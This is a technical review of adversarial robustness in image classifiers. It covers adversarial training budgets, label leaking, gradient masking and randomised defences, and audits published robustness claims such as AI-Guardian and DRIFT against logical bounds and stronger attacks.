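Training at an L-infinity budget gives much less protection against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) built adversarial digits on three undefended networks and tested them on the MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.3. Their attack kept the total change small but put no limit on any single pixel. At one setting, it fooled the trained network on 94.5% of 1,000 digits. The changes to a successful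 digit added up to 34 on average, and the most-changed pixel moved by 0.97. PGD reached its highest success rate, 99.9%, only at ε = 0.8, with a total change of 270.

### Fixed and random training budgets

Kurakin and colleagues had tried adversarial training on ImageNet with one-step attacks a year before Mądry and colleagues' work. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions. When they used the same ε throughout training, the network became robust only to attacks with that ε.

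To fix this, they drew a new ε for every attacked image. Each ε was the absolute value of a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16 (on the 0–255 scale), so small budgets were more common than large ones. The table shows top-1 accuracy after training with the one-step attack towards the least likely class.

| ε (of 255) | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, many steps | True class, many steps |
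|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 23.2% |

The trained network's accuracy against the one-step attack was almost constant for perturbation budgets from 2 to 16, a range where the undefended network's accuracy was about 30%. Against the many-step attacks, the trained network did hardly better than an undefended one, and against the attack on the true class it did slightly worse.

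Mądry and colleagues also trained at a single ε, yet their networks resisted attacks at smaller budgets, probably because they trained with PGD, which produces more varied images than a one-step attack. One-step training at a fixed ε can leave a network vulnerable to smaller perturbations, as catastrophic overfitting does. Drawing ε at random trains the network on more points along the one-step attack's direction but leaves it undefended in other directions.

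Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM, a one-step attack, was reasonable for training at a small budget ε, where the loss is often close to linear and FGSM lands near the points that PGD finds. At large ε, the network trained on FGSM images learned to recognise them but had no robustness to PGD. As ε grew, the perturbations that PGD found also aligned less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it.

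One-step methods have improved since then but still fail at large budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested one such method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. N-FGSM adds random noise to the image before the step. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM training gave 22.7% accuracy and training with ten steps of PGD gave 23.8%. At 32/255, the figures were 0.0% and 4.1%.

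Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on many-step attacks, without success, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues' experiments on network size fit that suggestion. Their smallest networks learned to classify clean digits but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images.

### Training at large budgets

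Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network failed at perturbation budgets just above 0.3, so Sharma and Chen retrained it at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested each network at the budget used to train it.

| ε in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

At budgets from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy was again 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, except at 0.7, where it was 10.28%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, of which 1,135 are 1s and 1,028 are 7s, so the networks were evidently answering "1" for every image, or "7" in the one exception. An attack can't change a constant answer, which is why accuracy was the same with and without one. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest budget at which this network could learn.

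Shaeiri and colleagues showed that the failure at 0.4 was a problem of optimisation. They too found that training from random weights stalled at budgets above about 0.35, and changing the optimiser, batch size or architecture did not help. But when they started from the weights of a network trained at 0.3 and continued at 0.4, training succeeded within five passes through the data. Raising the budget ε from zero by 0.01 per pass also worked.

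| MNIST network | Clean | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| Trained at 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Budget raised gradually to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

To see why the starting point mattered, they plotted the loss along the straight line between a network's initial and final weights. For small budgets, the plot was a smooth bowl, which gradient descent can follow to the bottom. As ε grew, the plot lost that shape when the initial weights were random but roughly kept it when they came from a network trained at ε = 0.3.

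On CIFAR-10 the same approach gave much weaker results:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| Trained at 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Trained at 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

A larger training budget makes the curve start lower and fall more slowly. The network trained up to 32/255 is the most accurate of the three at that budget, but it misclassifies two thirds of clean images. It may have lost some accuracy because Shaeiri and colleagues left out data augmentation (random variations of the training images) during the extra passes.

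Later results also show low robust accuracy at large budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, an 18-layer network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 scored 47.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, compared with the 10% it would score by giving every image the same answer.

### The claim of 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.5

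Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST network at 0.5. Under the attack they had used in training, their network trained at 0.4 kept about 89% accuracy, and the one trained at 0.5 kept about 80%. The 80% figure cannot be that network's worst-case accuracy.

The paper scales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier has to give that square one label, and the most accurate choice is "1", the most common digit, which makes up 11.35% of the test set. Worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.5 is therefore at most 11.35% for any classifier, regardless of training.

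The 80% is the network's accuracy against one particular attack, 25 steps of 0.05, which missed at least 69% of the test images that some allowed perturbation would have fooled it on. Shaeiri and colleagues recognised the problem. They wrote that such a result "obviously should not be possible", and they looked for stronger attacks:

| Attack on the network trained at 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training attack (steps of 0.05) | 80% |
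| 1,000 steps of 0.01 | 30% |
| 2,000 steps along the gradient itself, without the sign | 14–20% |
| Upper bound on worst-case accuracy | 11.35% |

Even the strongest of these attacks did worse than painting every image grey, which requires no gradient. In the third attack, the step was 50,000 times the gradient, so the gradients must have been tiny. The network shows gradient masking, which means its gradients mislead the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. It had learned to defeat a coarse version of PGD, much as networks trained on FGSM learn to defeat FGSM.

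When the team trained with a perturbation budget of 0.5 and a finer attack of 200 steps of size 0.005, the model's accuracy under that attack was 30%. They came to believe that training at 0.5 would be impossible if the attack used in training were accurate enough.

The bound does not rule out the result at 0.4, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so ink and background remain distinguishable. The stronger attacks also did not noticeably lower that network's accuracy. Its 89% is therefore plausible, though still only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

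### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in more recent networks, with gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points at 8/255 between robust CIFAR-10 models and undefended ones of the same architecture.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on five sets of small medical images, such as tissue slides and X-rays. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Training at 4/255 lowered it by 2 to 12 points on clean images, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, these networks scored between 57% and 74%, while undefended networks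 scored almost zero. Training at 8/255 instead consistently lowered clean accuracy further, but only slightly.

They also ran an experiment that helps explain the loss of accuracy. They changed each training image by at most 4/255 so that an undefended network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the new dataset would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified 59.2% of real tissue slides correctly by the balanced measure, where guessing would give 11%. Patterns small enough for the attacker to reverse therefore carry real information about the class. A network trained to resist a budget of 4/255 must largely do without them, just as the robust classifier in the earlier Gaussian example ignores the weak features.

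Giving up these patterns can improve accuracy when images change for reasons other than an attack. Adversarial training helped on four of the five datasets when the test images had blur, noise, compression or similar damage. On tissue slides, it raised balanced accuracy on the damaged images from 24.9% to 45.8%.

Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. Ismalej and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at five budgets. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 89.3%. These are the averages of three runs with FGSM training:

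| ε in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Undefended network under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| 4/255 | 90.7% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| 8/255 | 90.9% | 80.4% | 66.1% |
| 16/255 | 90.7% | 72.1% | 29.6% |
| 32/255 | 85.9% | 53.3% | 3.8% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly as the budget increased to 8/255 and fell below its starting level only at 32/255. Ismalej and colleagues link the fall to a known instability of one-step training at large budgets. Their networks trained on the two scaled-gradient attacks, which change the image less, showed no comparable fall.

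In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, meaning that it keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. This could explain the rise, because regularisation helps when training data are scarce, and the MNIST networks saw only 1,000 digits. On ImageNet, which has far more images, Kurakin and colleagues lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy, or 0.6 with a deeper network. Those losses are small, but the training made the networks robust only to one-step attacks. The robust accuracies in the MNIST table are similarly limited, because the networks were tested with the same attack used in training.

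### Robust accuracy today

Since 2017, robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has risen by at least 20 percentage points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, lists entries from the RobustBench ranking as of March 2026, the highest of which scores 66.1% under AutoAttack and 88.7% on clean images. The list omits the top-ranked model, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is at least that high. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 figure of 45.8% came from a weaker test, 20 steps of PGD, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference between the scores.

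Two entries on the *Auto-ART* list come from the same 2021 work and differ in network size. Both are WideResNets, a common type of convolutional network whose names give the number of layers and then the width. The WideResNet-28-10 scores 63.4% under attack and 87.5% on clean images, and the WideResNet-70-16 scores 66.1% and 88.7%. The larger network has about seven times as many parameters but gains only 2.7 points of robust accuracy.

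Another WideResNet-28-10 on the list, from 2023, scores 63.9% under attack and 93.7% on clean images. It is about as robust as the 2021 network of the same size, but its clean accuracy is six points higher. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on more than the perturbation budget used in training and the size of the network, and better training methods can reduce it.

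## Checks on published results: when damage does not grow with the budget

Worst-case damage cannot fall as the budget grows, so if a published curve shows accuracy rising with the budget, an auditor can tell without access to the model that the attack missed some adversarial examples. A flat stretch is harder to interpret, because the model may withstand the larger perturbations or the attack may be failing to use the larger budget.

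### What the curve should look like

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turns common errors in published evaluations into a checklist. These are the checks that bear on the budget and the strength of the attack:

| Check | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises with ε | Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one | Logic rules out a fall in worst-case damage |
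| An unbounded attack succeeds on 100% of inputs | The attacker can replace the input with one from another class | Logical requirement, unless the model gives every input the same label |
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | They correct their direction along the way | Expected; failure suggests a badly run attack or misleading gradients |
| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | They have more information about the model | Expected; failure suggests misleading gradients |
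| Doubling the number of steps adds no successes | A converged attack has nothing left to find | Expected; failure means the attack stopped too early |

According to the guidelines, the success rate should rise strictly with ε, but this is not logically necessary. The rate stays level once every input is misclassified, and over any range of budgets that contains no input's margin (the smallest perturbation size that causes misclassification).

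The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the guidelines reject any claim of robustness beyond that distance on logical grounds. According to the guidelines, an L-infinity change of 0.2 also makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable to people. High accuracy at that budget would be suspicious, though not logically impossible.

PGD is not guaranteed to beat FGSM. The region it searches contains FGSM's end point, but it may never reach that point. A tester can guarantee that PGD does at least as well by including FGSM's perturbation among PGD's attempts. If PGD does worse on its own, the guidelines suggest plotting the loss at each step and trying a smaller step size. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, attacks with steps of one grey level generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although a few defences have required a million.

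The guidelines call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and a weak attack can still pass this check. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 40% at 4/255 and 5% at 8/255, but its accuracy under a weak attack is 70% and 45% at those budgets and reaches zero only at 64/255. The measured accuracy falls steadily to zero as the budget grows, but it overstates robustness by 30 to 40 percentage points at 4/255 and 8/255, the budgets that matter.

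### Flat curves with simple causes

Some flat curves of accuracy against budget are correct. CLIP's accuracy is already close to zero at 2/255, so a larger budget can barely lower it, and an MNIST network that separates ink from background by a threshold can withstand a range of budgets. Other curves are flat because the attack fails, for example when a single large step overshoots the region of wrong answers.

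An iterative attack can also take too few steps to use its budget. Without a random starting point, ten steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.039, so raising ε from 0.04 to 0.05 changes nothing. An auditor can spot this by multiplying the step size by the number of steps and comparing the result with ε.

### Label leaking

A network trained on attacked images can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues found this on ImageNet when they used FGSM both to train Inception v3 and to test it. They compared it with a network trained and tested with the one-step attack towards the least likely class. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

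| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, so it must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12.1% of the images. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause "label leaking".

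FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In two-class logistic regression, the change is −εy·sign(w), which is one fixed pattern for the first class and its negative for the second. A deep network trained on thousands of such images can learn to read the label from the pattern, though a linear model cannot. On ImageNet the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe a single step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise. A larger ε makes the pattern more prominent, which may explain why accuracy rises between ε = 2 and ε = 8.

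The least likely class depends only on the image and the network, so a perturbation aimed at it adds no information about the true label. Accuracy in that row stays below clean accuracy but barely changes as the budget grows. Many-step attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained in the same way to a few per cent, so removing the label leak does not make a one-step test reliable.

The effect also disappears with iterative attacks, even those that use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues presume that these attacks produce more varied and less predictable perturbations. The final perturbation depends on every step of the attack, so the network has no simple pattern to learn.

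Label leaking can go unnoticed if accuracy under attack stays below clean accuracy. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the version attacked without it. The paper retested an MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits at ε = 0.3. The attack still caused more errors than it corrected, so comparing the two accuracies had not revealed the leaking. For one-step tests, the paper recommends replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

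### Gradient masking

A model's gradients can weaken an attack in several ways. In the simplest case, the gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the original image at every ε. If this happens on only some images, accuracy drops at small budgets as the model misclassifies the images with usable gradients, and then levels off.

Preprocessing can have the same effect. A defence that rounds pixel values before classification has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The tester can keep the rounding when computing the prediction but ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient can also be accurate at the original image but misleading a little further away, as in networks trained on FGSM images.

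To detect masking, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends attacks that do not need the defended model's gradient:

- Gradient-free attacks estimate a useful direction from the model's outputs.
- Hard-label attacks use only the predicted class. They need many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident.
- Transfer attacks build the perturbation on a similar undefended network.
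- Random search tries a few hundred thousand perturbations on each of about a hundred inputs.

The guidelines advise comparing the results image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, the accuracy measured under PGD overstates the model's robustness, and gradient masking is the likely reason.

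### Noisy gradients in randomised networks

Some networks make random choices at every prediction, for example by adding noise to the input or switching off random units. The attacker computes a gradient from one set of random draws, and the network classifies the result with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when such an attack fails. For a linear classifier, the L2 length that a perturbation needs to change the answer to a given wrong class is

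r = (score of the true class − score of the wrong class) / (‖g‖₂ · cos α)

where g is the gradient of that score gap at prediction time and α is the angle between the attack and the direction that closes the gap fastest. At 60 degrees the attacker needs twice the minimum length, and at 90 degrees or more no length is enough.

Averaging the gradient over more random draws reduces the angle. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and each draw adds random noise of length 10, roughly at right angles to it. If the network averages over so many draws that its own noise is negligible, the attacker needs the following budgets:

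| Gradient samples | Length of remaining noise | cos α | Budget needed, relative to a noise-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 times |

More gradient samples therefore strengthen the attack at the same ε. Däubener and Fischer confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under attack fell for every type of randomised network as the attack used more samples. Their main tests used one-step attacks with an L2 budget, and they report the same pattern for L-infinity budgets and for 100 steps of PGD. Iterative attacks need fewer samples per step because they draw new ones at every step.

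They argue that extra samples can never completely remove the network's advantage, because the prediction has its own randomness. However, they also show that the number of draws the network uses for its prediction hardly matters: one CIFAR-10 network scored 47.2% under attack with a single draw and 47.0% with 100. By the same calculation, as the attacker takes more samples, the average shift in the score approaches that of a noise-free attack, leaving only chance variation around that average.

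For a randomised model, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first fixing the random draws and checking that the attack succeeds without the noise. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. With the noise restored, a tester should keep adding gradient samples until accuracy stops falling. Gradient-free attacks are less useful as a check, since the ones available in 2019 did poorly against randomised models.

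### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian is a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2023. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) found that every plot in one of the defence's published figures showed attack success falling in places as the budget rose. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at ε = 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at ε = 1.0. Any perturbation that succeeded at 0.75 was also allowed at 1.0, so the true success rate at 1.0 was at least 20%.

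The curves also never reached 100%. The original paper claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at ε = 2.0, which is twice the full range from black to white. An attacker needs only half that budget to replace any image with any other.

These contradictions proved that the original tests were too weak, but the defence could still have been sound, so Carlini re-evaluated the models the developers had released. At ε = 0.25, a budget the original paper had used, his attack reduced the models' accuracy to 0%, although his introduction gives the figure as 8%, compared with a claimed 98%. The developers acknowledged that the attack worked.

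### A flat curve from 2025

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, tested a network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. The thesis compares this random-set network with an ordinary one under FGSM and ten steps of PGD. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with ε on the 0–1 scale:

| Network and attack | Clean | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
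|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, FGSM | 92.08% | 41.54% | 20.88% | 9.18% | 5.81% | 4.43% | 4.05% |
| Random-set, FGSM | 93.53% | 63.42% | 61.73% | 61.67% | 61.53% | 61.12% | 60.35% |
| Random-set, PGD | 93.53% | 60.23% | 59.98% | 59.97% | 59.97% | 59.97% | 59.97% |

The random-set network passes the simplest checks. Its accuracy never rises with ε, PGD does slightly more damage than FGSM, and FGSM clearly works on the ordinary network. But the plateau in its accuracy is a warning sign, because raising the PGD budget fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. PGD also took steps of 1/255, so the last two columns of its results barely test budgets above 0.039.

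Manchingal says the attacks do not affect the network because it makes precise, correct predictions with a gradient of zero. A zero gradient would produce this curve, but by preventing the attacks from changing the images. About a third of the images fail at the smallest budget and almost none fail after that, as expected when masking affects only some images. The accuracy is also surprisingly high for a network whose training, as the thesis describes it, is much like that of an ordinary network. It is close to the 66.1% that the best network on the *Auto-ART* list scores at 8/255 under a stronger test.

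None of this proves that the network is fragile. Three attacks would test that directly: a hard-label attack at 8/255, a transfer attack from the ordinary network, and a version of PGD whose loss uses the scores before the final activation, where the gradient is less likely to vanish. If accuracy stayed near 60% under all three, gradient masking would no longer be a good explanation. A sweep up to ε = 0.5, with step sizes to match, would test the attack itself, because at that budget the attacker can turn every image grey, and no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

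### A sweep that ignored the defence

*DRIFT* passes images through a randomised set of four small learned filters before a fixed, pretrained network. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions, so that a perturbation built through one filter works poorly through another. Its budget sweep ended at 59% accuracy at 20/255, but the attack used the gradient of the undefended network, so the accuracies in the sweep are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

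The paper also reports adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account by averaging gradients over its random choices. At 4/255, adaptive PGD reduced the accuracy of the paper's two vision transformers to 56.7% and 48.2%. Both are below the 59% measured in the sweep at five times the budget.

An experiment with parts of the training objective removed shows how little the non-adaptive figure reveals. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255 for the transformer ViT-B/16:

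| Training objective | Non-adaptive PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Without the terms that separate the gradients | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Full objective | 74.7% | 56.7% |

The non-adaptive attack ranks the two versions in the wrong order and does not reveal the 48-point difference between them. The adaptive results are much better evidence for the defence, but they are also upper bounds.

*DRIFT* includes two checks for gradient masking. The first finds a median gradient length of 1.67, so the gradients do not vanish. The second compares the slope that the gradient predicts in random directions with the slope measured from small changes to the image, and finds median differences of 0.005 to 0.008. These differences are at least as large as the slopes being checked, because a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 features and a gradient of length 1.67 therefore has a typical slope of only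 0.004 in a random direction.

The other check is a plot showing that the loss is smooth around an image. The plot extends 3/255 in L2 distance along each of two random directions. A full L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 is about 500 times as long in L2 distance, so the plot covers almost none of the region that an attacker can search.

An adaptive sweep would be more conclusive than either check. The tester would repeat the attack at increasing budgets, from 2/255 until accuracy reached zero, and at each budget would add gradient samples until accuracy stopped falling. Because there are only four filters, the tester may be able to compute the gradient through each one and remove the sampling noise. If accuracy at 4/255 stayed near 50% under both this attack and a gradient-free attack on the full defended system, the claim of robustness would be much stronger.

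## Experiments on the data: variance, separation and choice of images

Researchers can test how the data affect an attack by changing the inputs, retraining the classifier and attacking it again at the same budget ε. Removing the directions in which the data vary least made simple digit classifiers much harder to attack, but hardly helped a convolutional network. Other experiments changed the pixel values or which images were used. Nearly all of this work uses images, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of data.

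### What the studies agree on

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how properties of the training data affect robustness. The table gives its main conclusions, each with a qualification from the survey.

| Property | Conclusion | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | A robust classifier needs more training examples than one that is only accurate | For linear classifiers, the difference vanishes if the classes are much further apart than ε |
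| Number of features | More features make a classifier more vulnerable | MNIST digits enlarged to the size of CIFAR-10 images still give more robust classifiers than CIFAR-10 does |
| Density | Classes whose examples lie close together are easier to defend | Attacks that start from examples in sparse regions still work after adversarial training |
| Separation | Classes that lie further apart are easier to defend | Papers measure the distance in different ways, which need not agree |
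| Label noise | Wrong labels in the training data make a classifier more vulnerable | The proof covers classifiers that fit the wrong labels, and stopping training early reduces the harm |

Xiong and colleagues found that the papers mostly agree on the direction of each effect. However, few papers study more than one property at a time, and the properties are hard to change separately. For example, removing features lowers the dimension but can also bring the classes closer together.

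Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found by contrast that adding pixels did not make a linear support vector machine (SVM) easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and retrained the SVM. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. The √d rule describes networks, whereas a linear SVM with a penalty on large weights can spread the same total weight over more pixels.

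Two findings about feature variance in the surveyed papers also seem to conflict, but both fit the Gaussian error formula. As Xiong and colleagues recount, Izmailov and colleagues showed that features with small variance in both classes cause vulnerability if the class means are close together. Lee and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian classes with separated means, reducing the variance within each class can increase robustness. In the formula, less noise helps when the budget ε is below half the gap between the means and hurts when it is above. A low-variance feature is therefore a liability if its class means are less than 2ε apart and the classifier relies on it.

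### Why low-variance directions can get large weights

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) used principal components (directions ranked by variance) to explain how low variance can make a linear classifier fragile.

A linear classifier's score is a sum of contributions, one from each component. If the data have standard deviation σᵢ along component i and the classifier gives that component weight vᵢ, the component's contribution has standard deviation |vᵢ|σᵢ. Two components therefore influence the score equally only if the magnitudes of their weights are inversely proportional to their standard deviations. The classifier needs a large weight to use the information in a direction where the data barely vary.

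The attacker can move an input further along such a direction than the data normally go. A move of length t along component i changes the score by |vᵢ|t, however small σᵢ is. Here is the effect for two invented components with equal influence:

| | High-variance component | Low-variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the data | 2 | 0.1 |
| Weight that gives the contribution a standard deviation of 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
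| Change in score from a move of 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The same move in standard deviations | 0.05σ | 1σ |

Suppose an image gets a score of 1 from each component, 2 in total. The smallest L2 change that brings the score to zero is 2/√(0.5² + 10²), or about 0.2, and almost all of it lies along the low-variance component. A classifier that used only the high-variance component would give the image half the score, but the attacker would need a change of 1/0.5 = 2, about ten times as large.

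The argument applies only to directions that help to separate the classes, since training should give the others little weight. Bhagoji and colleagues found roughly the pattern they expected in the weights of a linear SVM trained on MNIST. Many components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. The first component was an exception, with both the highest variance and the largest weight. It lies close to the direction between the class means, so much of its variance comes from the separation of the classes.

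### Removing the low-variance components

Bhagoji and colleagues then kept only the first k components, trained new classifiers on the reduced data and attacked them. They used MNIST and a set of smartphone motion recordings, each with 561 features, of people walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. In all the tests below, the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. The success rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

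| Classifier | Attack and budget | Components kept | Success with no defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST | Optimal L2 attack, 0.5 | 80 of 784 | 99.0% | 19.8% |
| Network, MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 40 of 784 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| Network, MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.11 | 40 of 784 | 91.6% | 48.9% |
| Network, MNIST | Iterative L2 attack, 1.0 | 40 of 784 | about 65% | 29.5% |
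| Network, MNIST | Iterative L2 attack, 1.5 | 40 of 784 | about 90% | 63.8% |
| Linear SVM, motion data | Optimal L2 attack, 0.5 | 70 of 561 | 77.3% | 48.3% |

The network has two hidden layers of 100 units each. Clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7% for the network, from 91.5% to 90.6% for the SVM on MNIST, and from 96.7% to 94.4% for the SVM on motion data.

The defence shifts the curve of damage against budget to the right without flattening it. FGSM needed ε = 0.11 to fool the undefended network on 90% of the digits and ε = 0.23 to fool the defended one as often, so an attacker can cancel the gain by roughly doubling the budget.

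In a second set of tests, Bhagoji and colleagues built attacks against the undefended SVM and tried them on the defended ones. The first 331 components of MNIST hold 99% of the variance. Removing the other 453 cut the attack's success from 100% to 56.7% at an L2 budget of 1.0. With 100 components left, success fell to 5.9%. Much of the perturbations' effect therefore came from directions that account for very little of the data's variance.

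These tests alone don't prove that low variance is the cause, because removing components also leaves the classifier with fewer features, which could help by itself. A variant that Bhagoji and colleagues call anti-whitening separates the two explanations better. It keeps every component but multiplies each by a power of its standard deviation, so that low-variance components shrink further and need even larger weights to have any influence. When they multiplied each component by its variance, the success of a one-step L2 attack at 1.5 against the network fell from 72.4% to 34.4%, compared with 39.2% when they kept only 40 components. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 97.3%. Because the network still had every component, having fewer features cannot explain the gain.

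On a convolutional network, however, removing components improved robustness only slightly. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that the method destroys the local detail that convolutional layers use. Convolutional networks were the best classifiers for MNIST at the time, so the defence worked mainly on models that few people would have chosen for images.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin had described a similar weakness in geometric terms a year earlier. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. To classify them correctly, a decision boundary has to cut the sheet in the right place, but its angle to the sheet hardly matters. A boundary that cuts straight through is far from most images, while one tilted until it is almost parallel to the sheet passes close to every image, just off the sheet.

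They calculated how little such a tilt affects accuracy. Suppose the data are Gaussian and centred on zero, with variance 1 along the sheet and v across it. Let θ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the sheet. Changing the angle from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the predicted class of a share of the inputs equal to

(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

The table lists the shares that the formula gives for v = 0.000001. The last column gives the L2 margin, cos θ, of an input on the sheet at a distance of 1 from its centre.

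| Tilt θ | Inputs that change class, compared with 9° | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | – | 0.99 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.017 |

Increasing the angle from 9° to 81° makes the margin about six times smaller but changes the answer on only 2 inputs in 1,000. A robust classifier and a fragile one can therefore have almost the same clean accuracy.

In a linear classifier, a tilt towards a low-variance direction means a large weight on it. Bhagoji and colleagues think training produces that weight because the classifier is using real information in the direction. Tanay and Griffin instead attribute it to overfitting, in which the classifier uses the direction to fit chance patterns in the training set.

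The first test used artificial images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. Pure noise then replaced 5% of the images, so no classifier could have an error below 2.5% on new images. With a suitable penalty on large weights, an SVM's weights pointed within 3 degrees of the line between the class means. Without the penalty, the SVM fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and its weights pointed 87 degrees away from that line. Barely visible changes were then enough to make it misclassify images.

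On MNIST 3s and 7s, they trained SVMs with seven penalty strengths. The angle grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty to 83 degrees with the weakest, and test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, and low-variance directions began to dominate the weights. The weights never tilted toward directions with no variance, because an SVM cannot fit training examples using a direction in which they don't differ.

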